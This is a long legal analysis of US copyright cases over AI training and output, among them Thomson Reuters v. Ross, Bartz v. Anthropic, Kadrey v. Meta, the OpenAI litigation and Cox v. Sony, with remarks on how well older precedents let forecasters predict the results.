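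Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross so that lawyers could type a question in ordinary English and get relevant passages from about ten million court opinions. The program needed examples of which passages answered which questions, so Ross hired a company called LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant.

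The memo writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write their questions. The passage they labelled "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote used for that question. Ross therefore benefited from how Westlaw's editors had matched headnotes to passages, as well as from how they had worded the headnotes. Ross's customers never saw a headnote, because the program could only return text from the opinions.

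Ross's own expert said that the questions based on 2,830 headnotes closely resembled those headnotes and differed significantly from the judicial opinions. Judge Stephanos Bibas reviewed all 2,830 headnotes himself and held that no reasonable juror could deny that Ross had copied 2,243 of them. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he thought he needed no expert because he was "an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes".

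### Judge Bibas's two opinions

In September 2023 Judge Bibas left fair use to a jury because the answer depended on what Ross had done with the headnotes. He relied on *Sega* and a similar case about the PlayStation, in which companies had copied a rival's code to make their own products work with it. He thought the use would be transformative if Ross's program had only analyzed the language of the headnotes to learn how to find passages in opinions, but not if Ross had used them to reproduce the editors' creative work.

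Judge Bibas postponed the trial shortly before it was due to start in August 2024 and asked for new arguments. On February 11, 2025, he began a second opinion with the remark that "a wise man knows when he is wrong" and ruled against Ross on fair use without a jury (Bibas, 2025).

Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* reports that the first and fourth fair use factors favoured Thomson Reuters and the second and third favoured Ross.

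- **Purpose.** Ross was a business, and it used the headnotes to build a tool that did much the same job as Westlaw. Bibas now set *Sega* aside because it concerned computer code, which the defendant had to copy to reach the parts that copyright does not protect. Ross could have hired lawyers to write questions from the opinions.
- **Nature of the work.** Headnotes involve some creativity but much less than a novel does.
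- **Amount used.** Ross gave its customers none of the headnotes. Bibas quoted Judge Leval's sentence from the Google Books opinion about how much of a work becomes accessible to the public.
- **Market effect.** Ross meant to compete with Westlaw. It could also have harmed a potential market for headnotes as AI training data, and Ross had not shown otherwise.

Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, objected that Bibas barely engaged with *Google Books*, *HathiTrust* and *iParadigms*. The objection is fair, because Bibas used *Google Books* on the third factor, where it helped Ross, but gave it no real role on the first, the subject of its main holding. Ross had copied text to make other text searchable, and it displayed less of the copied text than Google did.

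The Supreme Court issued no fair use ruling between Bibas's two opinions; its latest, *Warhol*, came out four months before the first. With the same precedents and largely the same facts, Bibas first thought a jury could find for Ross, then decided that no jury could. Precedent alone would not have been enough to predict which of these readings he would settle on.

### UpCodes and the argument on appeal

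Bibas let Ross appeal before any trial on damages. Two months before the hearing, the Third Circuit decided another fair use case, and Ross built its argument around that decision. In that case, ASTM, a standards organisation, had sued UpCodes for posting ASTM's standards in full. UpCodes runs a website where people can search and read building codes, many of which incorporate technical standards written by private bodies such as ASTM.

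On April 7, 2026, the Third Circuit agreed with a trial judge in Pennsylvania and held that UpCodes was likely to succeed on its fair use defense against ASTM. Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) notes that the court also cited a 2023 ruling in which the federal appeals court in Washington found fair use in a similar ASTM case. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains that UpCodes copied word for word but for a different purpose, to tell people "only what the law is". ASTM had also failed to prove that the website was taking its market.

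At the hearing on June 11, Ross's lawyer told the judges that the UpCodes decision alone was enough to reverse Bibas, and that Bibas's ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution", according to the Third Circuit (2026) transcript. The comparison with UpCodes had some force, since both companies helped people find out what the law is, and only UpCodes had copied its plaintiff's text onto the screen.

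Thomson Reuters had better evidence of harm than ASTM, though. Its brief, quoted in Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, described the copying as aimed at "creating a commercial substitute for the original". It cited the loss of some customers and reproduced an advertisement in which Ross compared itself with Westlaw. It also played down the comparison with Google Books.

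The judges' questions were a better guide to the result than UpCodes. Ritti and Whitford (2026) reported in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that the judges spent much of the hearing on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative. Those questions fall under the fourth and first fair use factors, both of which Bibas had decided for Thomson Reuters. Judge Emil Bove asked why Ross was anything more than another legal search engine, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. Ross's lawyer conceded that "at some level" the two products were the same to a user. Sterne Kessler's lawyers warned before the ruling that UpCodes could be "a double-edged sword" for Ross, because the outcome in UpCodes had depended on a failure to prove market harm.

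### The Third Circuit's ruling

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit affirmed. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", although Ross had presented it as one about the future of legal AI. The court held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose while aspiring to compete directly with Westlaw.

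The court also accepted that Thomson Reuters could lose a licensing market. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court found the market for headnotes as AI training text to be "rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters used the headnotes to train its own AI search function, and the court did not think the absence of licences to other companies disproved the market.

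Mills goes too far in treating this as a general rule that training is unfair wherever a licensing market is emerging. Montgomery-Reeves relied on the similar purpose and the direct competition when she summarised the holding. A company whose product did not compete with its sources could distinguish the case, even if the sources' owners had begun to sell licences.

The search engine cases left it unclear whether companies won because users saw so little of the work or because the owners had no established business to lose. Ross and UpCodes help separate these explanations, which would lead to opposite results in Ross. Users saw no headnotes, but Thomson Reuters had a large legal research business that Ross was trying to take, and Ross lost. UpCodes showed its users complete standards and won, after ASTM failed to prove that it was losing its market. Both cases suggest that forecasters should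 give more weight to proven competition and less to how much of the work users see. However, two cases from one court don't settle the matter, especially as the UpCodes ruling was only preliminary.

The harm also differed from the one in Google Books, where Judge Leval worried that people would read snippets instead of buying the book. Lawyers who switched to Ross had found another way to do their research, not a free source of Westlaw's headnotes. The Third Circuit therefore counted competition from a product that contained none of the plaintiff's text. Authors say chatbots cause them the same sort of harm.

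### Authors Alliance's objection

Authors Alliance, which supports authors who want their work widely available, thinks the courts should never have reached the question of fair use. It relies on the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording if there are only a few ways to express a fact or idea, because otherwise the first person to write it down would in effect own it.

Authors Alliance's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025) described headnotes as copied judicial text with some basic paraphrasing, and found almost no creativity in any single one. The group argued that Judge Bibas had misunderstood the merger doctrine when he declined to apply it because "there are many ways to express points of law from judicial opinions". In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), it accused the appeals court of the same mistake and of doing "a disservice to fair use".

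Westlaw's guidelines give the objection some support, since editors have little freedom if they must be accurate and are supposed to stay close to the court's language. The objection is weaker for the 2,243 headnotes on which Ross lost. Bibas chose those because the memo questions looked like the headnotes and unlike the opinions, so in each case the editor had evidently used different words from the judge's.

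If a later court accepted the merger argument, Ross would win because it had copied nothing protected. The ruling would not resolve whether training on protected works is fair use, and the only appellate precedent on that question could disappear.

Ross is trying to get the ruling overturned. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Ross told a website tracking AI lawsuits it intended to go to the Supreme Court. In November it asked all the Third Circuit's judges to rehear the case, which appeals courts rarely agree to do. It argued that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

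### How far Ross reaches

Lawyers disagree about what the ruling means for chatbots. Before the hearing, *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) listed three differences between this case and those against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: Ross's system did not generate text, headnotes are not very creative, and Ross competed more directly with the company it had copied from.

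The Third Circuit stressed the first of these, noting that Ross's system "cannot generate original expression". Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* says the court made a point of explaining that this was not a generative AI case. The distinction could help either side. A chatbot does something new with its training text, which makes its purpose look more transformative than Ross's, but it can also write things that compete with that text, which Ross's program could not.

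The ruling should worry chatbot companies more because headnotes involve little creativity. Novels and newspaper articles get stronger protection, so if copying headnotes was unfair, the second factor won't help these companies. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sides with rightsholders. But few authors could show, as Thomson Reuters did, that advertisements targeted them by name and that customers had left. On balance, the ruling is moderately bad news for chatbot companies, mostly because of its reasoning on licensing.

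### The Copyright Office report

The US Copyright Office registers copyrights and advises Congress. On May 9, 2025, three months after Bibas's second opinion, it released what it called a pre-publication version of a long report on generative AI training. President Trump dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the next day.

The Office expected the answer to vary with the facts. It thought training a large model on varied works would often be transformative. But it rejected the argument that such training is non-expressive, reasoning that a language model learns from how writers choose and arrange their words as well as from what the words mean. It also rejected the comparison with human learning, since a person who reads a book keeps only an imperfect impression and cannot produce text at the speed of a computer.

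The Office sided with rightsholders on two disputed points about market harm. It said that lost licensing fees should count where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. It also accepted market dilution as a kind of harm, while admitting this was "uncharted territory". It thought knowing use of pirated copies should weigh against a company but not decide the case on its own.

Courts do not have to follow the Office, and within seven weeks two California judges had disagreed with it. In their June 2025 rulings, neither accepted its view of licensing, and one also rejected its view of dilution, which the other accepted. Sixteen months later, the Third Circuit took a position on licensing close to the Office's.

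### Bartz v. Anthropic

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. Anthropic had started collecting books in 2021 by downloading them from pirate libraries. It later hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and then spent millions of dollars on printed books, many of them second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

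In a June 23, 2025 ruling, Judge William Alsup treated AI training, scanning purchased books, and keeping pirated ones as three separate uses and applied the four fair use factors to each.

Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" because Anthropic had copied the books to build a system that could write new text. He compared this to a reader who studies earlier writers in order to write something different. The authors had not claimed that Claude ever gave users infringing copies of their books. Anthropic ran software between the model and its users to block such output, and Alsup likened this to the limits Google had placed on snippets. Here, the search-era precedent worked much as OpenAI and others have hoped it will in later cases, allowing a company to copy entire books if it controls the output.

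Alsup saw no relevant harm to the authors' market. He compared their complaint about competing books to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many books. He accepted for the sake of argument that a market for licensing books as training data might develop, but held that copyright did not entitle the authors to it.

Alsup found that scanning the bought books was fair use for a narrower reason. Anthropic had replaced each copy it owned with one that took up less space and was easier to search, without adding to the number of copies or giving any to other people. He drew partly on *Betamax*, whose second holding, on home recording, helped a company that made copies itself.

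Alsup treated the pirated books differently. Anthropic kept them in a permanent general-purpose library, whether or not it used them for training. He thought that building this library was a separate use, and that a good purpose later could not excuse taking books that Anthropic could have paid for. He found that all four fair use factors weighed against the company. He also pointed out that in the earlier cases Anthropic relied on, the copying had generally begun with copies that someone had bought or could lawfully use.

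### The Bartz settlement

The ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library. In July 2025, Alsup allowed the three authors to represent everyone whose registered books were in two of the pirate collections. This greatly increased the damages Anthropic could face, because statutory damages grow with the number of works. The parties announced a settlement in late August, about three months before the trial was due.

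The $1.5 billion deal received final approval in July 2026, according to both Mills and the Associated Press. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to destroy its models. The authors released only past claims, so they can still sue over infringing output.

The deal excluded most of the pirated copies, many of which were duplicates or books not registered with the Copyright Office in time.

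Anthropic's settlement paid roughly $3,000 a book for how the company got the books, not for training on them. Alsup had already held that the training was fair use. Under his ruling, a company that had bought and scanned the same books would have owed nothing.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a suit against Meta by thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman. Meta had downloaded their books from pirate libraries and trained its Llama models on them.

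Meta had first tried to get licences and discussed spending up to $100 million. It found that publishers often didn't hold the necessary rights and that it would have to approach the authors one by one. After the question reached its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta dropped the effort and turned to the pirate libraries.

Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative. The books' creativity counted against Meta, but he gave it little weight. He thought it reasonable to copy whole books because a model learns more from them, much as judges had accepted complete copies for search engines. He spent most of the opinion on the fourth factor, the effect on the market, where the authors could have argued three kinds of harm.

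The authors claimed that Llama could reproduce their books, but experts who tried could not get it to produce more than about 50 words from any of them. The authors also claimed to have lost licensing fees for training. Chhabria called that argument circular, as Alsup in effect had. Every company that copies without permission could have paid for a licence, so if the lost fee counted as harm, the fourth factor would always favour the copyright owner.

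The third argument was market dilution. Chhabria thought it would often succeed, but the plaintiffs had barely made it. He said a flood of AI novels would probably not hurt famous writers, whose readers specifically want their books. But it might badly damage the market for ordinary romances and spy stories, and could keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

Judge Vince Chhabria called Alsup's comparison of AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write inapt, because teaching children does not give one person a machine that can produce endless competing books in very little time. He also did not think the earlier fair use cases settled the question, because none involved a tool with a similar capacity to flood a market.

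A Meta expert had found no effect on the authors' sales, and the authors had no evidence of dilution to rebut that finding. Chhabria ruled for Meta but wrote that the authors had "made the wrong arguments". He expected companies to lose many such cases if plaintiffs produced a better record.

Dilution will still be hard to prove. Plaintiffs have to show how much worse the competition is because the company trained on protected books. Counting AI books on Amazon doesn't show this, because a model trained only on old or licensed books could also write romances. Plaintiffs need evidence of sales with the existing model and an estimate of what sales would have been if the company hadn't trained it on protected books.

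Chhabria also thought the pirated downloads had to be judged together with the training they were for, not as a separate use. Piracy could still matter if it helped keep the pirate libraries in business, but the authors had little evidence that it did. He postponed deciding their claim that Meta had also shared books with other people while downloading them, which file-sharing software can do.

### The factors side by side

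| Use and judge | Purpose | Nature | Amount | Market | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross: training (Bibas, 2025) | Against | For | For | Against | Not fair |
| *Bartz*: training (Alsup, 2025) | For | Against | For | For | Fair |
| *Bartz*: scanning bought books (Alsup, 2025) | For | Against | For | Neutral | Fair |
| *Bartz*: pirated library (Alsup, 2025) | Against | Against | Against | Against | Not fair |
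| *Kadrey*: training (Chhabria, 2025) | For | Against | For | For | Fair |

"For" means that the factor favoured the company. The first factor matches the result in every row, and the fourth never contradicts it. A forecaster can largely ignore the second factor, the nature of the work, because it favoured only Ross, which lost. A forecaster can probably ignore the third too, unless a model reproduces its training text.

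Judges write up the factors after they have formed a view of the case, so the table partly reflects how they explain their decisions. It is more useful for identifying what is in dispute than for predicting the outcome. In June 2025, the two California judges agreed about the purpose of the use, and almost all their disagreement concerned the effect on the market and the pirated copies.

### The OpenAI litigation

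Those two questions are now before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. The requests for summary judgment in *In re OpenAI* cover suits by authors and news publishers, and outsiders have filed 56 friend-of-the-court briefs.

Sag filed one of the briefs, in support of neither side. He argues that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* "did not announce a new rule", relying on a principle he finds in *Sega*, *iParadigms*, *HathiTrust* and Google Books. Under that principle, technical copying is fair if it does not communicate the author's expression to a new audience and there is no significant market harm to outweigh it. He thinks training qualifies as long as the model does not reproduce the works it was trained on, and that courts should judge this by how people use the product under realistic conditions.

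He also argues that copyright owners cannot claim the market for a transformative use, and that nobody could license text on the scale of the internet. In his view, many existing AI deals show only that companies will pay for convenient access or to avoid a lawsuit. He describes dilution as a "speculative" collective harm that individual copyrights are badly suited to address, but he does not rule out a claim of "indirect expressive substitution" in appropriate circumstances.

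The Copyright Alliance quotes the defendants as saying that fair use applies "for all the same reasons" as in the earlier cases, and disputes this over several pages of its brief. It argues that training has no transformative purpose, that *Warhol* undermined the decisions OpenAI relies on, and that Google Books and the image search cases are distinguishable. The same part of the brief cites licensing deals, including one between OpenAI and the Associated Press from July 2023 and one that Princeton University Press made in August 2026. The Alliance also cites *VHT v. Zillow*, in which a searchable collection of photographs was not fair use.

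The distinction has a factual basis. Google's search tools told people where to find a book or picture, and Judge Leval saw no market for the snippets. A chatbot may give people what they wanted without sending them elsewhere, and companies now pay for training text. But both California judges knew most of this and still found the purpose highly transformative, which weakens the Alliance's position.

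Sag is largely right about the first factor. Alsup's comparison with snippet limits and the judges' acceptance of copying whole works came from the older cases with little change. Sag is less convincing about the rulings as a whole. Alsup's separate treatment of the pirated library had no real counterpart in the search cases, and Sag disagrees with it because he regards OpenAI's "unsavory sources" as part of the fourth factor. Chhabria's dilution theory was also new, though it did not decide his case.

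The Third Circuit's ruling also fits poorly with one continuous principle, because Ross lost even though it communicated no headnotes to its users. Sag's version of the principle can explain this result through its exception for significant market harm, but the principle predicts less as more cases fall within that exception. His brief cites the Ross case on only one page.

A 1994 Second Circuit ruling against Texaco, which had photocopied scientific journal articles for its researchers, may help Stein resolve the licensing argument. The court avoided the circularity problem by counting lost licence fees only in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". It ruled against Texaco partly because a clearing house already sold photocopying licences. Both Sag and the Copyright Alliance cite the case, which binds Stein, unlike the California rulings. He could accept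 that training is transformative and still find that the newspapers, which have signed deals with AI companies, have a licensing market to protect, while most novelists do not.

### The government's position

The Trump administration has sided with the AI companies. In July 2025 the president said that an AI company could not be expected to pay for every article or book its systems learn from. The Justice Department turned that position into a legal argument in its September 2026 brief in the OpenAI litigation, which was much more favorable to the companies than the Copyright Office's position sixteen months earlier.

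The Justice Department's stance on AI has had no visible success in court so far. Ross drew the Third Circuit's attention to a statement from the department. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports Thomson Reuters's reply that the statement did not support the fair use defence. The court ruled against Ross within weeks. The statement arrived long after the hearing, so the ruling is weak evidence about the government's influence. The department's views will probably matter more if Ross reaches the Supreme Court, since the justices often ask for them when deciding whether to take a case.

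### What the older rulings foresaw and missed

The search engine cases were a good indication that courts would care about purpose. Someone reading the Google Books decision in 2015 could have predicted that judges would accept the copying of whole books, even for profit, and would look closely at what users received. Judges Alsup and Chhabria did both. The Ross ruling would have surprised that reader, unless they had noticed that Google was not trying to sell a replacement for the books it scanned.

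The search cases gave almost no warning about piracy, which has been by far the most expensive issue. Google scanned books that libraries owned, Arriba's crawler visited public websites, and the pirated pictures in *Perfect 10* had little effect on the result. A budget for AI lawsuits based on these cases would have covered a loss on training, but not a $1.5 billion payment for piracy after a win on training.

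The file-sharing cases were the better guide to Anthropic's book downloads. The Ninth Circuit had to decide in *Napster* whether users were infringing before it could hold the company responsible. It held that downloading whole songs was not fair use, even for users who said they were sampling them before buying. Anthropic had likewise downloaded books it could have bought. Lawyers usually treated *Napster* as a secondary liability case, so it was easy to overlook as a precedent about a company's own downloads.

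Plaintiffs have since begun to make separate claims about how companies obtained their data. According to Mills, Canadian news publishers who sued Anthropic on October 19, 2026 allege that it scraped their sites in breach of the sites' terms and bypassed technical protections. The second allegation relies on the 1998 ban on breaking digital locks, so a ruling that training is fair use might not defeat it.

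Licensing was foreseeable, but from a different set of cases. In Google Books, Judge Leval found no market for snippets because nobody sold them. Texaco's photocopying case showed that a court could count lost licensing fees once such a market existed. A forecaster in 2015 needed to make a business prediction, that AI companies would start paying for text, and a legal one, that a court would count those payments. The legal question is still uncertain because the Third Circuit and two California judges disagree.

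None of the older rulings dealt with dilution. Sobel made the best forecast of it in 2017, reasoning mainly from the technology. No plaintiff has yet won on the theory, but the authors suing OpenAI have now made it central to their case, so Judge Stein may be the first to decide it on a fuller record than Chhabria had.

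## Liability for what users do with AI, 2024–2026

Besides suing over training, The New York Times accused OpenAI and Microsoft of contributing to infringement by people who got ChatGPT to reproduce the newspaper's articles. The obvious forecast from *Betamax* and *Grokster* was that the companies would win, because ChatGPT has many lawful uses and OpenAI does not advertise it as a way to read newspapers for free.

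That forecast failed throughout 2025 and came true in 2026.

### The companies lose in 2025

The test that New York courts were using came from a 1971 Second Circuit decision, according to law professor Tyler Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026). It imposed liability on a company that knows of someone's infringement and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it. The news organisations suing OpenAI relied on material contribution, which doesn't require proof that the company encouraged infringement.

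On April 4, 2025, Judge Stein refused OpenAI and Microsoft's request to dismiss the claim. At that stage, a judge has to assume that the facts in the complaint are true. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp*, a law firm's summary of the ruling, notes that the complaints included more than 100 pages of infringing output and that the Times had warned the companies before suing. Stein thought this was enough to suggest that the companies knew, or should have known, what their users were doing.

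The companies had also invoked the staple-article rule. He gave four reasons why the cases they cited did not end the matter:

- Courts had decided those cases on summary judgment or after a trial, not on the complaint alone.
- The cases concerned inducement, whereas the news organisations alleged material contribution.
- The defendants had no ongoing relationship with the people who infringed.
- The defendants had not built their products from the plaintiffs' works.

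The contrast between inducement and material contribution fits *Grokster* better than *Betamax*, where the studios based their case on the sale of the machine. *Betamax* and *Napster* both supported the point about ongoing relationships more firmly.

Ben Anderson read the law the same way in a student note for a New York University law journal. He thought the staple-article rule might protect AI developers, but only those with no ongoing relationship with their users. He also saw that this gave companies a bad incentive. A developer that maintains that relationship can correct a model that has started to reproduce books, but doing so exposes it to liability. It would be safer if it released the model for anyone to download and then ignored it.

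Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, lost a similar motion. News and magazine publishers had attached 75 examples of its output to their complaint, alleging that 50 copied their work word for word and 25 mixed copying with close paraphrase. Cohere argued that it had to know about specific infringements by its users, which is the rule in the Ninth Circuit. The judge replied that having reason to know is enough in the Second Circuit. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc*, the publishers' claims of material contribution, inducement and vicarious liability all survived.

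On December 15, 2025, Stein ruled against OpenAI again, in a suit by Ziff Davis, the publisher of Mashable and CNET. Referring to his April opinion, he repeated that "knowledge of specific infringements is not required" (Stein, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

By then the Supreme Court had heard argument in *Cox v. Sony*. Edward Lee, the law professor who had criticised parts of the two California opinions, runs a blog about AI lawsuits called Chat GPT Is Eating the World. Its post on the Ziff Davis ruling said Stein's standard "may be legal error" if the justices decided *Cox* as many expected. It added that the decision would probably come before Stein reached summary judgment, giving him time to correct any mistake.

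### Cox v. Sony

In 2013 and 2014, record labels sent Cox more than 163,000 notices of alleged infringement, which identified subscribers by their internet addresses. Cox's thirteen-step policy began with polite warnings and ended with disconnection. Over those two years it disconnected 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

This evidence helped persuade a jury to award the labels $1 billion in 2019. The jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement, the two forms of secondary liability. On appeal in 2024, the Fourth Circuit rejected vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same flat fee whether or not they infringed. It upheld contributory liability because Cox had known about particular repeat infringers and kept them as customers to avoid losing revenue.

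On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a company is not liable for "merely providing a service to the general public," even if it knows some people will use it to infringe. The labels had to prove either inducement or that Cox's service was "tailored to" infringement, meaning it had no substantial lawful use. Cox had discouraged infringement by sending warnings and suspending accounts, and people use the internet for many lawful things.

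Material contribution, the basis of most claims against AI companies, was no longer enough. Ochoa, who would have preferred a narrower ruling, complains that Thomas discarded without discussion a test that appeals courts had used for over fifty years. He also faults the opinion for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. Sony could not know which of its customers would infringe, whereas a service provider may learn that a particular customer is infringing and then has to decide whether to keep serving them. The criticism is fair, and Stein had relied on the same distinction in April 2025.

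Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept aiding and abetting as a further ground for liability. She thought a provider could be liable if it intentionally helped a particular person infringe, and that a court could sometimes infer that intent from what the provider knew. Cox did not know enough to support that inference. After three notices about a family's connection, it would know that someone was likely to infringe again, but not which member of the household, or whether a neighbour had the Wi-Fi password.

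An AI company could fare worse under that approach than Cox did. OpenAI processes both the request and the answer, so it is much better placed to know what a particular account asked for and received. But only two justices took Sotomayor's view. She also warned that the majority had made the 1998 safe harbours obsolete for internet providers, because they no longer needed to act against infringers to avoid secondary liability.

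### The claims against AI companies collapse

Plaintiffs began dropping their secondary liability claims within months. Concord and other music publishers dropped theirs against Anthropic. OpenAI asked Stein for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling based only on the parties' written claims and answers, and argued that the Times could not meet the new standard. The Times did not defend its claim, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*. The publishers suing Cohere also dropped their contributory claim.

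The Times and the Daily News instead tried a new theory against Microsoft, in which the alleged infringer was OpenAI rather than a ChatGPT user. They alleged that Microsoft had built a computing platform exclusively for OpenAI, designed it to train OpenAI's models and filled it disproportionately with the Times's work. They were trying to fit the "tailored to infringement" route to liability.

In August 2026 Stein refused to let the newspapers add a new contributory infringement claim. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* quotes him as finding that they "have not demonstrated good cause" for amending their complaints. That standard mostly concerns whether a party acted promptly, so the refusal is weak evidence about the theory's merits. He dismissed the material contribution claims over ChatGPT's users with prejudice,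 which means the newspapers cannot bring them again. He dismissed Ziff Davis's claim on the same terms, except that it may refile over newer models such as GPT-5.

Microsoft (2026) then asked the judge to dismiss the book authors' contributory infringement claim, calling it "materially identical" to the one he had dismissed from the newspapers' cases.

Stein denied OpenAI's motion as moot because the newspapers had already agreed to what OpenAI wanted, so he never had to decide whether *Cox* protects a chatbot. A judge could still have distinguished *Cox*, since an internet provider carries whatever its customers send, while OpenAI built the system that writes the answer. The Times's failure to make this argument is still telling, because it had pursued the claim since December 2023 and had won the only ruling on it.

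The newspapers also had less to lose by giving it up because they had other claims against OpenAI. A plaintiff who can sue a company for making a copy has less need to prove that the company helped someone else make it. Ziff Davis, for example, separately accused OpenAI of direct infringement through ChatGPT's output, and OpenAI had not asked Stein to dismiss that claim.

### Scoring the Betamax forecast

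A forecaster relying on *Betamax* in January 2025 might have given an 80% chance that the Times's claim against OpenAI over its users' infringement would fail. With a deadline of December 2025, that forecast scores 0.64 on the Brier scale, because the claim had not yet failed. With a deadline of December 2026, it scores 0.04. *Betamax* would have led the forecaster to the right winner and close to the right rule, but it was no help in predicting the date. Capacity for lawful use again protects a company that does not encourage infringement.

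It is harder to say whether the forecaster was right for good reasons. The narrower reading of *Betamax*, that a company risks liability if it stays involved with its users, had correctly predicted Napster's defeat and did well again in 2025. It failed in 2026, when the Supreme Court gave a service the protection that Stevens had designed for a product. A cruder reading, that a product with substantial lawful uses is safe, would have wrongly predicted a win for Napster but correctly predicted the outcome of the Times case.

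The Supreme Court provided better evidence than either reading in the summer of 2025. On June 30 it agreed to hear Cox's appeal, as the federal government had recommended, and declined to hear the labels' own appeal over vicarious liability. The question it accepted for review described the appeals courts as having "split three ways" over *Grokster*. Anyone forecasting the OpenAI case now knew that the standard Stein had applied in April might not last. They could not be sure how the Court would rule, but they had good reason to move well away from the view that his opinion had settled the matter.

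The December blog post did roughly this. It gave no probability, and it came two weeks after the oral argument, when many observers already expected Cox to win. But it identified the part of the standard that was at risk and was right about the order of events. Its conditional form also made it useful to anyone with a separate estimate for *Cox*. For example, someone who gave Cox a 75% chance of a broad victory, and the claim against OpenAI a 90% chance of failing after such a victory and a 40% chance otherwise, would put the overall chance of failure at about 78%.

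Law professors disagreed about how much the ruling would change. Ochoa mentions that another professor, Guy Rub, expected lower courts to find ways around *Cox*, and that one court had already distinguished it on grounds Ochoa considered tenuous. *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims*, from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, predicted that most plaintiffs suing AI companies would drop their contributory claims or lose them. The second prediction has been more accurate for AI so far, though mainly because plaintiffs dropped these claims before judges could look for ways around *Cox*.

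### Midjourney and inducement

The best remaining test is a suit by film studios against Midjourney, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed. According to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, Midjourney first argued in its defence that it could not police tens of millions of users, who included the studios themselves, and that it relied on copyright owners to send notices.

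In July 2026 Midjourney followed OpenAI in asking for judgment on the contributory claim. It argued that the studios had not alleged any affirmative encouragement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). Unlike the Times, the studios opposed the motion. MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026) quotes their reply that the complaints are "replete with allegations" of Midjourney's intent to facilitate infringement. They added that the motion did not address vicarious liability.

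Judge John Kronstadt had not ruled on the motion by mid-October 2026, when PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) listed it as pending. A win for Midjourney would be the first decision to apply *Cox* to an AI company over a plaintiff's objection. If the studios win, the ruling will show that a well-drafted inducement claim can survive *Cox*, at least until the court considers the evidence.

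The main question is therefore what counts as encouragement. Grokster had tried to attract Napster's former users. Few AI companies have done anything so obvious, but in September 2025 the studios sued the Chinese company MiniMax, saying that it advertised its video generator's ability to copy famous characters, under the slogan "a Hollywood studio in your pocket". The slogan alone could mean that the product makes films cheaply. Advertisements that show the characters would be much stronger evidence of encouragement.

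Judges were fairly generous about such claims before *Cox*. The judge in a suit by artists against Stability AI first dismissed the inducement claim as too vague, as JD Supra's *Andersen v. Stability AI* recounts, but later let an amended version proceed. The judge in the Cohere case accepted that promoting a product as a "tool to receive the latest news" could be inducement. That reasoning seems doubtful now, because people can get the latest news without infringing, and under *Cox* a company induces infringement only if it encourages it through specific acts.

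Ochoa expects copyright owners to argue that a company that knows about specific infringing material must intend the infringement. *Cox*, read literally, rules out this argument. Under *Grokster*, a failure to filter output is also not enough by itself to show intent.

The "tailored" route looks even less promising for plaintiffs. A general image generator can draw many things that nobody owns, so it easily passes the *Betamax* test. A model trained and sold to draw a single Disney character might fail it.

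### Vicarious liability and direct copying

*Cox* did not change vicarious liability, which requires neither knowledge nor intent. The studios should find it easier to prove that Midjourney can supervise its users than that it profits directly from their infringement, because every request goes through its system. On profit, Midjourney can cite the Fourth Circuit's reasoning that a flat fee is not a direct benefit from infringement. But that court also noted that the labels had no evidence that anyone chose Cox for the chance to infringe. The studios may be able to find people who paid for Midjourney because it could draw Darth Vader.

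A vicarious infringement claim still requires an infringing user. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the plaintiffs originally tried to avoid this requirement by alleging that all of Llama's output was an infringing adaptation of their books, but the judge dismissed the claim.

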